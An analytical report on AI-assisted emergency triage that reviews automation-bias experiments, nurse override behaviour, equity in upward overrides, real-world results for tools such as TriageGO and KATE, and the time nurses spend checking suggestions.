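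Researchers have planted errors in AI suggestions to measure how they affect reviewers' accuracy. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks, while a supposed AI system suggested a grade for each. The suggestions for the first ten, a training set, were all correct. Some of the next 40 were wrong, and on those the accuracy of even very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. The readers may have come to trust the system after ten correct suggestions, and clinicians could come to trust a new triage tool in the same way if they notice no errors in its first week.

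The task resembles triage because the radiologists had to pick a level on an ordered scale and the software suggested one. But a radiologist has only the image, whereas a triage nurse can ask the patient another question. The study also compared good advice with bad advice, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done with no advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

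The physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average over all six cases, so if the flawed set did no harm on the three cases with correct advice, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. These physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, several times what a triage nurse gets, but they had no patient in front of them whose condition could have shown that the advice was wrong.

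The experiment closest to emergency care had a milder result. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other providers watched 12 simulated cases of injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. For each case, they heard a spoken report of about 90 seconds, then had 30 more seconds to decide. A simulated AI system displayed recommendations in half of the cases. Each participant saw 12 recommendations, of which nine were right and three were wrong.

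Despite the planted errors, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the AI's information and recommendations as with no AI. In 31 decisions, the provider had already chosen the right answer when a wrong recommendation appeared, and the provider switched to the wrong one in only two of them. The timing probably protected providers, because the recommendation came at the end of the report, after many had decided. In about a third of the decisions, the provider had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared.

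This experiment had the time pressure and the kind of staff found in an emergency department. Unlike in triage, though, the questions were yes or no, nearly all the participants were physicians, and they knew that nobody would be hurt. One surgical resident thought real cases would be harder and expected to be more afraid of going against the AI. Others worried that if they ignored a recommendation, colleagues might lose trust in them or they might face legal trouble.

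Laboratory results may overstate automation bias among experienced staff. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that did and did not find this bias. Many of those that found it used paid online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did something close to their real work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. The two medical experiments with large effects do not fit this pattern well. The pattern is therefore a reason for caution about the size of the effect, but it does not guarantee that triage nurses are immune.

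### What is known about nurses

There is little direct evidence on triage nurses. None of the experiments closest to triage gave nurses a mix of right and wrong ESI suggestions and counted how often they corrected the wrong ones and overrode the right ones, so any values of *r* and *f* for a triage desk are guesses until a department measures its own.

The nursing experiment most similar to AI-assisted triage concerned remote monitoring. Researchers at Ohio State University asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to judge how likely patients were to need urgent care, with help from AI predictions. AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, a summary from an association of nurse leaders, reports that the more accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, and that performance dropped sharply when the prediction was wrong. The task is close to decision point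 B because participants had to judge who was heading for an emergency. But nearly all of them were students, who have less experience to help them recognize a wrong prediction.

In an experiment by Kücking and colleagues, 223 physicians and nurses judged whether the skin around a wound had softened from moisture. Tajima's *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (2026) reports that correct AI advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by ten, while wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy. With correct advice, someone who would be right half the time alone would be right about 91% of the time. Participants with more work experience were less susceptible to wrong advice.

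Tajima's study models how accurate software must be before nurses can safely use it. It estimates that novices on complex tasks need software that is at least 89% accurate to keep errors below 10%, though Tajima describes the thresholds as illustrative. Nursing data is so scarce that Tajima had to set the model's main values using experiments in which online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. The model counts the software errors that people accept but leaves out cases where they wrongly override correct suggestions, so the real accuracy requirement could be higher.

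Studies of nurses who already use AI triage have mostly collected their opinions. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* surveyed nurses in nine Shanghai emergency departments who had at least three months' experience with the same system, but it measured their intention to use the system, not their errors. In interviews for *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, nurses understood the value and risks of AI triage but were vague about their own responsibilities when using it. Nurses who are unsure whether correcting the software is part of their job may have less reason to look for its mistakes.

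### Rejecting correct advice

Providers can also make mistakes by trusting their own judgment too much. In the trauma experiment, 66 decisions were wrong when a correct recommendation appeared. The providers corrected 15 of them and left 51 unchanged. They missed most of the benefit of correct advice because of the same reluctance to change their decisions that protected them from wrong advice.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only their usual resources. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%. Some physicians may have seen a good answer and rejected it, and others may never have asked the right question, but the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish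 these explanations.

A nurse who keeps an incorrect initial triage level after the software suggests the correct one makes a wrongful override, which raises *f*. A department that treats overrides as a sign of healthy independence will reward this error.

*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) raises the question of whether a nurse's opinion adds anything to a model's prediction. In September and October 2024, 574 triage nurses at six Mount Sinai emergency departments in New York answered yes or no to whether each patient would be admitted, covering 46,912 visits. The researchers compared their answers with the predictions of a model trained on earlier visits. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 86.7%. When the researchers added the nurse's answer to the model's as a vote, accuracy was 86.2%.

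The model's inputs included the nurse's ESI level and triage note, and the ESI level was one of its three strongest single predictors, so much of what the nurses knew was in the model before they voted. The model might have done worse without a nurse's assessment, but the study did not test this. Its results therefore don't show that nurses can stop checking.

How the nurse's judgment and the tool's are combined also matters. A vote gives the nurse's opinion the same weight whether the nurse is certain or guessing. Nover and colleagues cite earlier work by Cameron and colleagues in which nurses did worse than a scoring tool overall but better when they felt confident. Cameron and colleagues suggested letting nurses overrule the tool only when they were sure. An override based on a specific fact, such as a patient's new confusion, is closer to that arrangement than to a vote on every patient.

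Accuracy is also a weak measure here. Only about one patient in five was admitted, so predicting that no one would be admitted would have been right about 80% of the time, nearly as often as the nurses, but useless. The nurses identified 64.8% of the patients who were admitted. With a lower cutoff, the model identified 70.8% and was still right more often overall than the nurses. Admission also differs from urgency, as the needle-stick injury shows. The study is good evidence that a hospital should rely on the model to plan its beds. It is much weaker evidence about whether a nurse should overrule a suggested level 3, particularly as the researchers combined the predictions afterward and did not test how nurses respond when they see a prediction.

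### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Overrides can also be unequal. In a study of 1.4 million emergency visits, researchers wrote an algorithm that applies the ESI criteria to each record, checking for the symptoms and vital signs that separate level 2 from level 3. They then compared the levels nurses had assigned to patients of different races and ethnicities with the same algorithm score, adjusting for the patients' condition and the hospital.

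The differences were concentrated among patients whom the algorithm rated as lower risk but nurses rated as more urgent. The researchers describe this as a "benefit of the doubt" that goes more often to relatively stable White patients. Much of the inequality therefore came from nurses using their discretion to move some patients to a more urgent level but not similar patients.

Nurses use the same discretion when they raise a suggested level 3 to the more urgent level 2. Suppose that software suggests level 3 for 100 stable White patients and 100 stable Black patients, and nurses raise 12 of the first group and 6 of the second. The nurses have missed no high-risk patients, and overall accuracy barely changes. But the White patients wait less on average than Black patients in the same condition, and the patients they overtake wait longer. A department that audits only undertriage would not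 detect this disparity.

The rule that a more urgent level should stand when the nurse has real doubt protects high-risk patients, but it is fair only if nurses are equally ready to feel that doubt for every patient. Requiring a specific criterion from decision point B for each upward override would help, because "new confusion" is easier to apply evenly than "looks unwell". The department should also compare upward and downward overrides by race, ethnicity and language among patients with the same suggested level.

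An algorithm that reads records cannot detect gray skin or labored breathing, so some of the upward changes were probably right. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026), an abstract presented at an emergency medicine conference, states that unequal access to care can confound observational comparisons of this kind, and that it is uncertain whether the differences reflect appropriate assessments. Accepting every suggestion would not remove the problem, because software trained on the levels nurses assigned can learn to favor the same kinds of patients the nurses did.

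### Do the proposed remedies work?

Recording a level before seeing the suggestion makes people less likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong, so it tends to raise both *r* and *f*. On the least disputed findings, the veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the software's output were four percentage points more accurate than the others when the software was wrong, and two points less accurate when it was right.

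If nurses using software as accurate as KATE behaved the same way, *r* would rise only twice as much as *f*, less than the 3.15 times needed, so final accuracy would fall by about half a percentage point. This is only an illustration, because the behavior was measured on findings in dogs' X-rays rather than triage levels, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. But it explains why raising average accuracy is a weaker reason for judging first than avoiding missed patients at points A and B, where a miss does far more harm than a needless upgrade.

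Time pressure from a queue may make nurses stick more closely to whichever triage level comes first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* cites two experiments in which people with less time stuck more closely to the software's prediction if they saw it at the start, or to their own answer if the recommendation came later. None of the participants were experts in the task, and *Stuck on Suggestions* calls the wider evidence on time pressure inconclusive. If the finding holds for nurses, whether they see the AI's suggestion before or after choosing a level would matter most on the busiest shifts.

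**Showing uncertainty.** Dratsch, a physician behind the mammography experiment, suggested displaying the probability of each output, according to *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, an article from the radiologists' society RSNA. In the best test of a similar idea, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 72 physicians trained in AI diagnose six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One randomly assigned group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light and numerical rating for each recommendation, averaged from three language models of different families.

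The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial cannot show which cue raised the scores. The benefit may be smaller at triage, because other models may easily spot errors that a researcher plants but make the same natural errors themselves. The language models that Srirag and colleagues tested agreed with one another more than with the correct ESI level, so three of them might well give a green light to the same missed level 2.

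Another option is for the software to withhold its suggested level when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this also increases false negatives. A false negative at triage is a high-risk patient whom nobody flags. Software that withholds a level should therefore display a notice and send the nurse back to point B, so that nobody mistakes the missing level for agreement.

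Explanations can make a wrong AI suggestion more convincing, even though they are often proposed as a safeguard. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over having no explanation. New triage nurses may be affected similarly, which is one more reason to check an explanation against the patient.

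The effect of requiring a typed reason depends on when nurses have to give one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants labeled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Requiring a reason only for overrides adds that kind of effort and will probably lower the rescue rate, which supports asking for one after every disagreement, whichever level the nurse keeps. The reason should still take only a few seconds to type. Ophthalmologists in a study cited in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* disliked having to justify their decisions because it added steps to their work.

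General courses on AI seem insufficient, since 20 hours of instruction did not protect the physicians in Pakistan. Practice on cases where the particular tool is known to be wrong might do better, because it would teach nurses where to look, for example at a suggested level 3 for a patient with normal vital signs and an unrecorded change in mental state. This is a reasonable inference from how these errors arise, but none of these experiments compared nurses with and without such practice.

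The choice of practice cases would matter, because ten correct suggestions in a row may have made the radiologists too trusting, and a set of mostly wrong suggestions could teach nurses to override everything. A sensible set would contain errors at roughly the rate the tool makes them, plus extra cases at the boundary between levels 2 and 3, clearly marked as extra. It should also include correct suggestions that look wrong at first, such as level 2 for a patient with a sore throat who forgot to mention her chemotherapy.

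## What happened when emergency departments used the suggestions

Experiments with planted errors show how people respond to bad advice, but not whether triage improves when nurses use a tool on real shifts. The fullest evidence on that comes from three emergency departments in the northeastern United States that adopted TriageGO, described in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025). Most of the evidence on KATE in daily use comes from hospitals and its vendor. A large Turkish comparison of a third product reports a drop in deaths that is too big to believe.

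### Three departments before and after TriageGO

Taylor and colleagues compared visits in the 180 days before each department launched the software with visits in the 180 days after, 174,648 in all. Nurses still assigned every triage level after the launch, so the results reflect nurses and software working together. The counts in the table come from Levin and colleagues, who later analyzed the same departments.

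| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Level 1 or 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Level 4 or 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| Critical-care patients assigned level 1 or 2 | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Time from arrival to first care area | 12 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

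After the launch, nurses assigned level 3, 4 or 5 to 17% of critical-care patients (those who later died in the hospital or went to intensive care), down from about 21% before. This is the most encouraging result, because patients at those levels might sit in the waiting room. Nurses assigned level 1 or 2 to almost exactly as many patients as before, so they found more of the sickest patients without rating more people urgent.

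Taylor and colleagues found no detectable change for patients who needed emergency surgery. There are probably too few of these patients to detect a modest improvement or decline.

The hospitals admitted fewer than 4% of the 32,300 patients at levels 4 and 5, which could be nearly 1,300 people. This suggests that nurses were not sending large numbers of very sick patients to the fast track, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because TriageGO uses the chance of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. A low admission rate at levels 4 and 5 therefore mainly shows that the tool sorted patients as its developers intended. It also doesn't show whether someone with a quickly treatable emergency, such as low blood sugar, waited too long and then went home.

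The growth of levels 4 and 5 does not prove that triage improved either. Some of it could reflect the new scale, because TriageGO does not count resources as the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) does.

*What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article about the study, reports that older patients became more common at the urgent levels and younger ones at levels 4 and 5. Shortness of breath became more common among high-acuity patients, and chest pain among low-acuity ones. One would expect these shifts from software that ranks patients with the same complaint by risk. They also mean that more people with chest pain will wait at level 4, so a department that adopts the tool should keep its rule that everyone with chest pain gets an early electrocardiogram.

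### Other explanations for the change

The study had no comparison department that went without TriageGO during the same months, so any other change around the time of a launch could have affected the results.

One such thing is the season, because winter brings more respiratory infections. Levin and colleagues date the launches between May 19, 2021, and April 4, 2023. A department that launched on either of those dates would be comparing a winter half-year with a summer one. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge seasonal trends as a possible source of error. Spreading the launches over two years reduces the effect of one-off events, such as a single wave of COVID-19, but not of a pattern that repeats every year.

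The mix of patients may also have changed. The departments received 7,840 more visits after the launches than before. If every extra patient had had a minor problem, levels 4 and 5 would have grown from 23.9% to 30.4% of visits with no change in how nurses judged patients. Even that extreme assumption accounts for only a little over half of the rise, and it can't explain why the number of patients at level 3 fell by 4,478. So the nurses' judgments, or the scale they were using, probably changed, but by less than the percentages suggest.

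Levin and colleagues attribute the extra visits to capacity that TriageGO freed, but this is hard to accept in full. After adjusting for other factors, they credit the tool with cutting the median stay by about 16 minutes, or 5%. That would make room for roughly 5% more patients, but visits rose by 9.6%. Freed capacity also may not attract more patients, since most people don't know whether their local emergency department has become faster.

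The shorter time to a first care area has a similar weakness. Patients at levels 4 and 5 can often go straight to a fast track without waiting for a bed, so the overall figure could drop from 12 minutes to 8 even if nobody with a serious illness reached a room sooner. The news article also reports that the sickest patients' time before transfer to critical care fell by more than two hours, but a triage level mostly affects what happens soon after arrival. A delay of several hours depends heavily on whether intensive care has a free bed, and in 2021 and 2022 that depended on the pandemic.

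It is reasonable to expect some benefit from moving four more of every 100 critical-care patients out of the slower queue, but Taylor and colleagues did not follow patients to find out whether better sorting improved their health. They used deaths in the hospital to identify who had been critically ill, not to test whether fewer people died.

### Who paid, and how the results were advertised

The manufacturer helped fund this research. In their later analysis, which Beckman Coulter's parent company Danaher funded, Levin and colleagues disclose that Taylor had research funding from Beckman Coulter. Hinson, who also co-wrote the NEJM AI paper, works for a Danaher subsidiary. Hinson, Levin and Johns Hopkins University are entitled to royalties on the technology. These interests matter for the choice of standard, because the researchers judged nurses by the outcomes TriageGO was built to predict,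 but they do not make the counts wrong.

*AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health* (2025), a Becker's Hospital Review announcement for a webinar with Hinson, goes further than the study by advertising "safe reclassification of 18.7% of mid-acuity patients". The figure is the relative drop in level 3's share of visits, from 48.8% to 39.7%. The two shares come from different patients in different months, so 18.7% is not the proportion of patients who were reclassified. Calling the change "safe" is a guess without data on later outcomes.

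The same announcement reports a 17.3% decrease in "time-to-care (median 58 minutes)" for critically ill patients. If 58 minutes is the size of the decrease, the original time was over five and a half hours, so "time-to-care" must mean something other than the wait to be seen. Buyers should ask which events mark the start and end of the measured time.

### Nurses who agreed did better

Taylor and colleagues also grouped the nurses by how often they agreed with TriageGO. Nurses with high agreement generally did better than the software would have done alone, while nurses with low agreement did worse than the software on every comparison.

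Agreement alone can't explain why nurses in the high-agreement group did better than the software, because a nurse who accepted every suggestion would do exactly as well as it did. These nurses must have overridden some suggestions, mostly ones that were wrong, so their results don't simply mean that nurses should agree more.

Suppose the software is right for 800 of 1,000 patients. One nurse overrides 100 suggestions, with 70 rescues and 30 wrongful overrides, and ends up with 840 correct levels. A second nurse overrides 350, with 100 rescues and 250 wrongful overrides, and ends up with 650. The second nurse caught more of the software's errors but did much worse overall.

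Taylor and colleagues also acknowledge that the high-agreement nurses may simply have been more skilled, with "greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (the decision-support tool). Better nurses can agree with the software more often even if they never see its suggestions. For example, say the software is right for 80% of patients, one nurse is right for 85%, and another is right for 60%. If the nurses' errors are unrelated to the software's, the first nurse and the software will both be right for 68% of patients, and the second nurse and the software for 48%.

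Some of the low-agreement nurses may still have been applying the ESI, which would reflect less well on the tool. The study would then have counted some of their overrides as mistakes even though they were correct under the ESI, making these nurses look both stubborn and inaccurate.

The data to distinguish these explanations probably exist. The departments have the levels that the same nurses assigned in the 180 days before the launch, and someone could run TriageGO on those records. If the nurses who later agreed most were already the most accurate, skill explains much of the pattern. If the groups were equally accurate before the launch and differed afterward, using the suggestions well is the better explanation. A better test would hide the suggestion for a random half of patients.

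These results may be compatible with those of Nover and colleagues at Mount Sinai, although the two seem to conflict. At Mount Sinai, adding nurses' votes to a model's admission forecasts did not improve the forecasts. If some nurses improved on the software and others made its results worse, an average over all nurses would hide the improvement. The Mount Sinai nurses also answered without seeing the forecast, so they could not pick out the cases where they had information the model lacked.

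A low agreement rate is a good reason for a manager to review some overrides with the nurse. By the study's measures, nurses with low agreement rates would have done better by accepting every suggestion, whatever the cause of their disagreement. A 90% agreement target is riskier, because the easiest way to meet it is to stop overriding suggestions for difficult patients, and the nurses who outperformed the software did so through their overrides.

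### KATE in daily use

UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts started using KATE at two campuses in February 2023. In April 2025 it announced that it would expand KATE to five more emergency departments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UMass Memorial expands AI triage tool to 5 more hospitals*. The hospital group had compared several products and liked that KATE required no extra training for nurses.

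Ken Shanahan, the emergency director there, told TechTarget that the accuracy of ESI levels had risen from around 55% to between 65% and 70%. These are the hospital's own figures, and it has not published how it measured them. The increase is plausible. Nurses in KATE's 2020 test were right about 60% of the time and KATE about 76%, so nurses who accept some of its alerts might well score somewhere in between.

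The definition of a correct level matters even more here than in a research study. If the hospital marks a level as accurate when it matches KATE's, every accepted alert raises the accuracy figure, even if the alert was wrong. A buyer who hears a number like this on a reference call should ask who decided the correct level and whether that person could see KATE's suggestion.

Shanahan also reported that fewer patients left without being seen and that staff filed fewer risk reports about triage. UMass Memorial was running other improvement projects in its emergency departments at the same time, so it is unknown how much KATE contributed to these changes.

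Inspira Health introduced KATE in mid-2024 and says that its undertriage rate for high-risk patients fell afterward, though the same uncertainty about the reference standard applies. According to Becker's Hospital Review, KATE's predictions now appear on more than 90% of emergency records at Inspira, up from 80% before the rollout. Nurses seem to be documenting more, which is a benefit in itself. But up to one patient in ten still has no prediction, so the absence of an alert does not always mean that KATE's prediction matched the nurse's triage level.

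Adventist HealthCare in Maryland announced its use of KATE in April 2025. The American Hospital Association's *Hospitals Are Harnessing AI to Enhance Patient Safety* (2025) credits the tool with helping to make triage there more accurate and waits shorter. The association has an interest in the tool's success, because Mednition, which makes KATE, lists the AHA Innovation Development Fund among its investors. Readers weighing the Maryland experience could ask Adventist for its waiting times and mistriage rates before and after the launch.

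The strongest finding in these accounts is that UMass Memorial chose to expand its use of KATE after two years. This suggests that nurses can work with the tool, but it is little evidence of how many patients received the right triage level because of it.

### A Turkish study with too many deaths

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) compared three triage systems at a busy public hospital in Istanbul. Nurses used the ESI for 6,000 adults, the Manchester scale for another 6,000, and Infermedica for 6,000 more. Infermedica is a program that asks about symptoms and recommends an urgency category. Patients waited 15 minutes on average with Infermedica, 25 with the ESI and 35 with Manchester. The odds of dying in the department were 39% lower with Infermedica than with the ESI, and 61% lower than with Manchester.

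This would be the most important result in the field if it came from a sound randomized trial, but the paper calls the patients randomized in one place and the design observational in another. According to the methods, a computer drew 18,000 patients from the roughly 69,000 visits in the hospital's records between October 10 and November 1, 2024, and divided them among the three systems, balancing age and sex. A triage trial has to allocate patients when they arrive. Boğa excluded people who visited more than once during the study or were transferred elsewhere after treatment, and nobody could have known on arrival which patients those would be.

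The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after the last visit, as an analysis of routine, anonymized data with no intervention beyond standard care. But standard triage in Turkey uses a three-color system, which was not among the three systems in the study.

The groups also do not look randomly allocated. Boğa sorted all patients into good, moderate and poor risk by what the paper describes as a common standard. Poor-risk patients made up 20% of the Manchester group and about 10% of each other group. Random allocation of this many people would almost never produce such a gap. Either the groups differed from the start or the triage system influenced the risk label, and either would undermine the comparison of deaths.

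The number of deaths is the bigger problem. The paper gives odds ratios without a table of deaths, but the margins of error allow a rough reconstruction. For two large groups with *a* and *b* deaths, the squared standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is approximately

1 ÷ *a* + 1 ÷ *b*.

The odds ratio for Infermedica against Manchester is 0.39, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.47. That interval implies a standard error of about 0.098 for the log odds ratio, which is consistent with about 150 deaths with Infermedica and 370 with Manchester. The comparison with the ESI is consistent with about 240 deaths in the ESI group. Together, these would be about 760 deaths in 23 days, or 33 a day, all inside the emergency department.

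Boğa had excluded everyone with unstable vital signs or an immediate need for lifesaving treatment, so about one in 24 patients who were well enough to wait for triage would have died before leaving the department. This reconstruction is approximate because the published ratios are adjusted for other factors, but it would have to be many times too high for the figures to be plausible.

The reported triage error rates are also inconsistent with the chart review. Two physicians reviewed 300 charts from each group, but the paper reports error rates of 0.93%, 2.17% and 2.70%, none of which corresponds to a whole number of charts out of 300. The table lists 57, 130 and 162 errors among 6,000 patients per group, as if the physicians had reviewed every patient's chart.

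Boğa warns several times against drawing causal conclusions, says the system's novelty may have influenced the results, and reports no ties to the companies. The warning about causation is too mild, because the mortality result should carry no weight in a purchasing decision until someone outside the hospital has examined the patient-level data.

Even without flaws, this study would provide little evidence about verification. The hospital gave its nurses 24 hours of training and told them to use the system they were assigned. Boğa recommends that hospitals let clinicians override such software, but does not report how often these nurses overrode it or whether they were right to.

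### Trials that could settle more

Reviews disagree about how many randomized trials of AI triage exist. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence–Based Nursing Interventions for Chronic Illness Care*, an umbrella review, lists a 2025 review by Yi and colleagues that counted five randomized trials among seven prospective studies. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* found six studies, which it describes as observational studies, cross-sectional evaluations and tests of systems in development. The two sets probably overlap a good deal, since both include two studies from Greece and one each from South Korea, Germany, Taiwan and China, and the smallest study in each has 146 patients. Yi and colleagues also assessed quality with STROBE, a checklist designed for observational research. If a vendor mentions randomized trials of AI triage, it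 is reasonable to ask which ones.

In a recent field trial, staff used a decision tree to choose where patients went. Researchers from Harvard and the Mayo Clinic had trained a model on nearly 50,000 visits to predict which patients would need a bed, then reduced it to a tree that staff could follow without software. They tried it for 13 weeks on 11,015 patients in Arizona, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Study: Triage Protocol Shows Promise in Easing ED Overcrowding*. The tree does not suggest an ESI level, but it is appealing to anyone who has to check it because every step is visible.

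The most useful forthcoming evidence is from Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, where Sax and colleagues are building a tool that predicts critical illness, admission and suitability for the fast track. The Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *Improving safety and quality of emergency care* describes plans to pilot the tool in two departments and then run a stepped-wedge trial. In such a trial, departments adopt the tool one after another, usually in random order, so researchers can compare departments with and without it in the same month. This addresses the seasonal problem that weakens the TriageGO study.

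AHRQ's *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department* says the tool is due to reach 21 departments, where the team will measure how quickly critically ill patients receive care, how well staff identify fast-track patients and how long patients stay. The NIH RePORTER database lists the grant as running until July 2028, so results may not come for some time. The researchers can learn about verification from those results only if they record the software's prediction and the nurse's level for every patient, along with the nurse's reason whenever the two differ.

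## What verification costs in time and attention

A vendor's claim that triage software saves time can refer to the seconds a nurse spends on each patient, the interruptions when the nurse and the software disagree, or how long patients stay in the department afterward. One can improve while another gets worse. A tool could add half a minute to every triage and still shorten the average stay by sending more people to the fast track. Researchers have measured patients' stays before and after departments began using TriageGO and have counted interruptions at triage desks in general, but they do not seem to have timed nurses checking a suggested level.

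### Seconds added to each triage

Some of the clearest evidence that a computer can speed up triage comes from a tool without AI. *Decreasing triage time* (Villa, Weber and colleagues, 2018) studied a city hospital that programmed the steps of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) into its electronic record. Median triage time fell from 5.9 minutes in the year before the change to 2.8 minutes in the year after, across about 65,000 visits. The share of level 1 and 2 patients who finished triage within 15 minutes rose from 64% to 75%. The tool followed the ESI's rules and made no separate prediction for the nurse to check. A hospital that introduces a better form and an AI tool at the same time could easily credit the AI with time the form saved.

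The figures for AI are weaker. Aqtam, Shouli and Alkorom (2026), in *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice*, cite a Chinese department where triage became 23% faster, and other work in which automated systems cut the average assessment from 8.5 minutes to 5.2. These reports are second-hand, and 8.5 minutes is a long baseline. The nurses observed in Tuscany took only 2.6 minutes, so a three-minute saving would be impossible there. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, conclude that AI reduces workload, but their supporting figures mostly measure how well models predict severe illness, not how long nurses work.

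The software's own response time ranges from a fraction of a second to about a minute. In tests by Aljohani and colleagues, the locally trained Qwen model needed 0.16 seconds per patient and GPT-4o about six seconds. GPT-OSS-120B took up to a minute, depending on how the researchers presented the record. Having several copies of the trained Qwen model vote on a level took 50 to 56 seconds and made the result less accurate. A nurse can take a blood pressure during a one-minute wait, but 200 such waits a day would add up to more than three hours if there were nothing else to do during them.

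Nurses also spend time on suggestions that match their own level. TriageGO displays a level for every patient, so if reading it and confirming the patient's identity took 10 seconds, a department with 200 visits a day would spend 33 minutes a day on this. KATE avoids most of that time by showing nothing when the levels match.

### How many disagreements to expect

In KATE's 2020 test, nurses matched the expert panel for 59.8% of patients, and KATE matched it for 75.9%. These figures put limits on how often nurses and the software disagree.

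Disagreements are rarest if KATE was right about everyone the nurses got right, and if both chose the same wrong level whenever both were wrong. The only disagreements are then the patients whom KATE alone got right:

75.9% − 59.8% = 16.1%.

They are most common if the nurses and KATE were never wrong about the same patient. Every error by either one then produces a disagreement:

40.2% + 24.1% = 64.3%.

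At 200 visits a day, that is about 32 to 129 disagreements. If each takes 45 seconds to settle, nurses spend about 24 to 96 minutes a day on them. The 45 seconds is an assumption that allows time for one more question to the patient and a one-line reason. If nurses have to repeat a vital sign and each disagreement takes two minutes, they spend between one hour and more than four hours a day.

At the low end of the range, KATE and the nurse disagree 32 times, and KATE is right every time. At the high end, KATE is right in about 80 disagreements and the nurse in the other 48 or so. A department with many disagreements has more nurse errors to correct, but its nurses also have to reject many more wrong suggestions.

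If nurses and the software made unrelated errors, they would disagree at least 90 times a day. KATE learned mostly from levels nurses assigned and probably makes some of the same mistakes, so the real number is likely lower.

Aljohani and colleagues measured disagreement directly by comparing each model's triage level with the nurse's. The trained Qwen model disagreed with the nurse on 26% of the children and GPT-4o on 57%, or 52 and 114 disagreements in 200 visits. They selected well-documented visits to one children's hospital, so a general department should count its own disagreements. In Fierce Healthcare's *Johns Hopkins' electronic triage tool boosts ER efficiency, saves bed hours*, Levin said that nurses "typically agree" with an early version of TriageGO, but the article gives no percentage.

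### Alerting only between levels 2 and 3

A department could cut the load by interrupting nurses only when one level is 1 or 2 and the other is 3, 4 or 5. With the trained Qwen model, 6.3% of the children were level 2 according to the nurse and less urgent according to the model. Another 2.6% were level 3, 4 or 5 according to the nurse and level 1 or 2 according to the model. Alerts would then appear for 8.8% of patients instead of 26%. (This uses the formulas in the paper. One of its captions defines these serious errors differently, as gaps of two or more levels.)

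| Software and alert rule | Alerts in 200 visits | Time at 45 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| KATE, every disagreement, fewest possible | 32 | 24 minutes |
| KATE, every disagreement, most possible | 129 | 96 minutes |
| Trained Qwen, every disagreement | 52 | 39 minutes |
| Trained Qwen, only across the 2/3 boundary | 18 | 13 minutes |
| GPT-4o, every disagreement | 114 | 85 minutes |
| GPT-4o, only across the 2/3 boundary | 60 | 45 minutes |

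The narrower rule removes two-thirds of the alerts with the trained Qwen model but only about half with GPT-4o, which often rated children as more urgent than the nurse did.

With the trained model, 34 disagreements a day would produce no alert. Most would be about whether a patient needs two resources, one or none, and few of these are worth an interruption. But the rule also ignores disagreements between levels 1 and 2, which are rare but can be deadly. This problem barely appears in the test on children because the researchers left out most level 1 patients. Some disagreements among levels 3, 4 and 5 come from typing errors that the nurse would want to correct.

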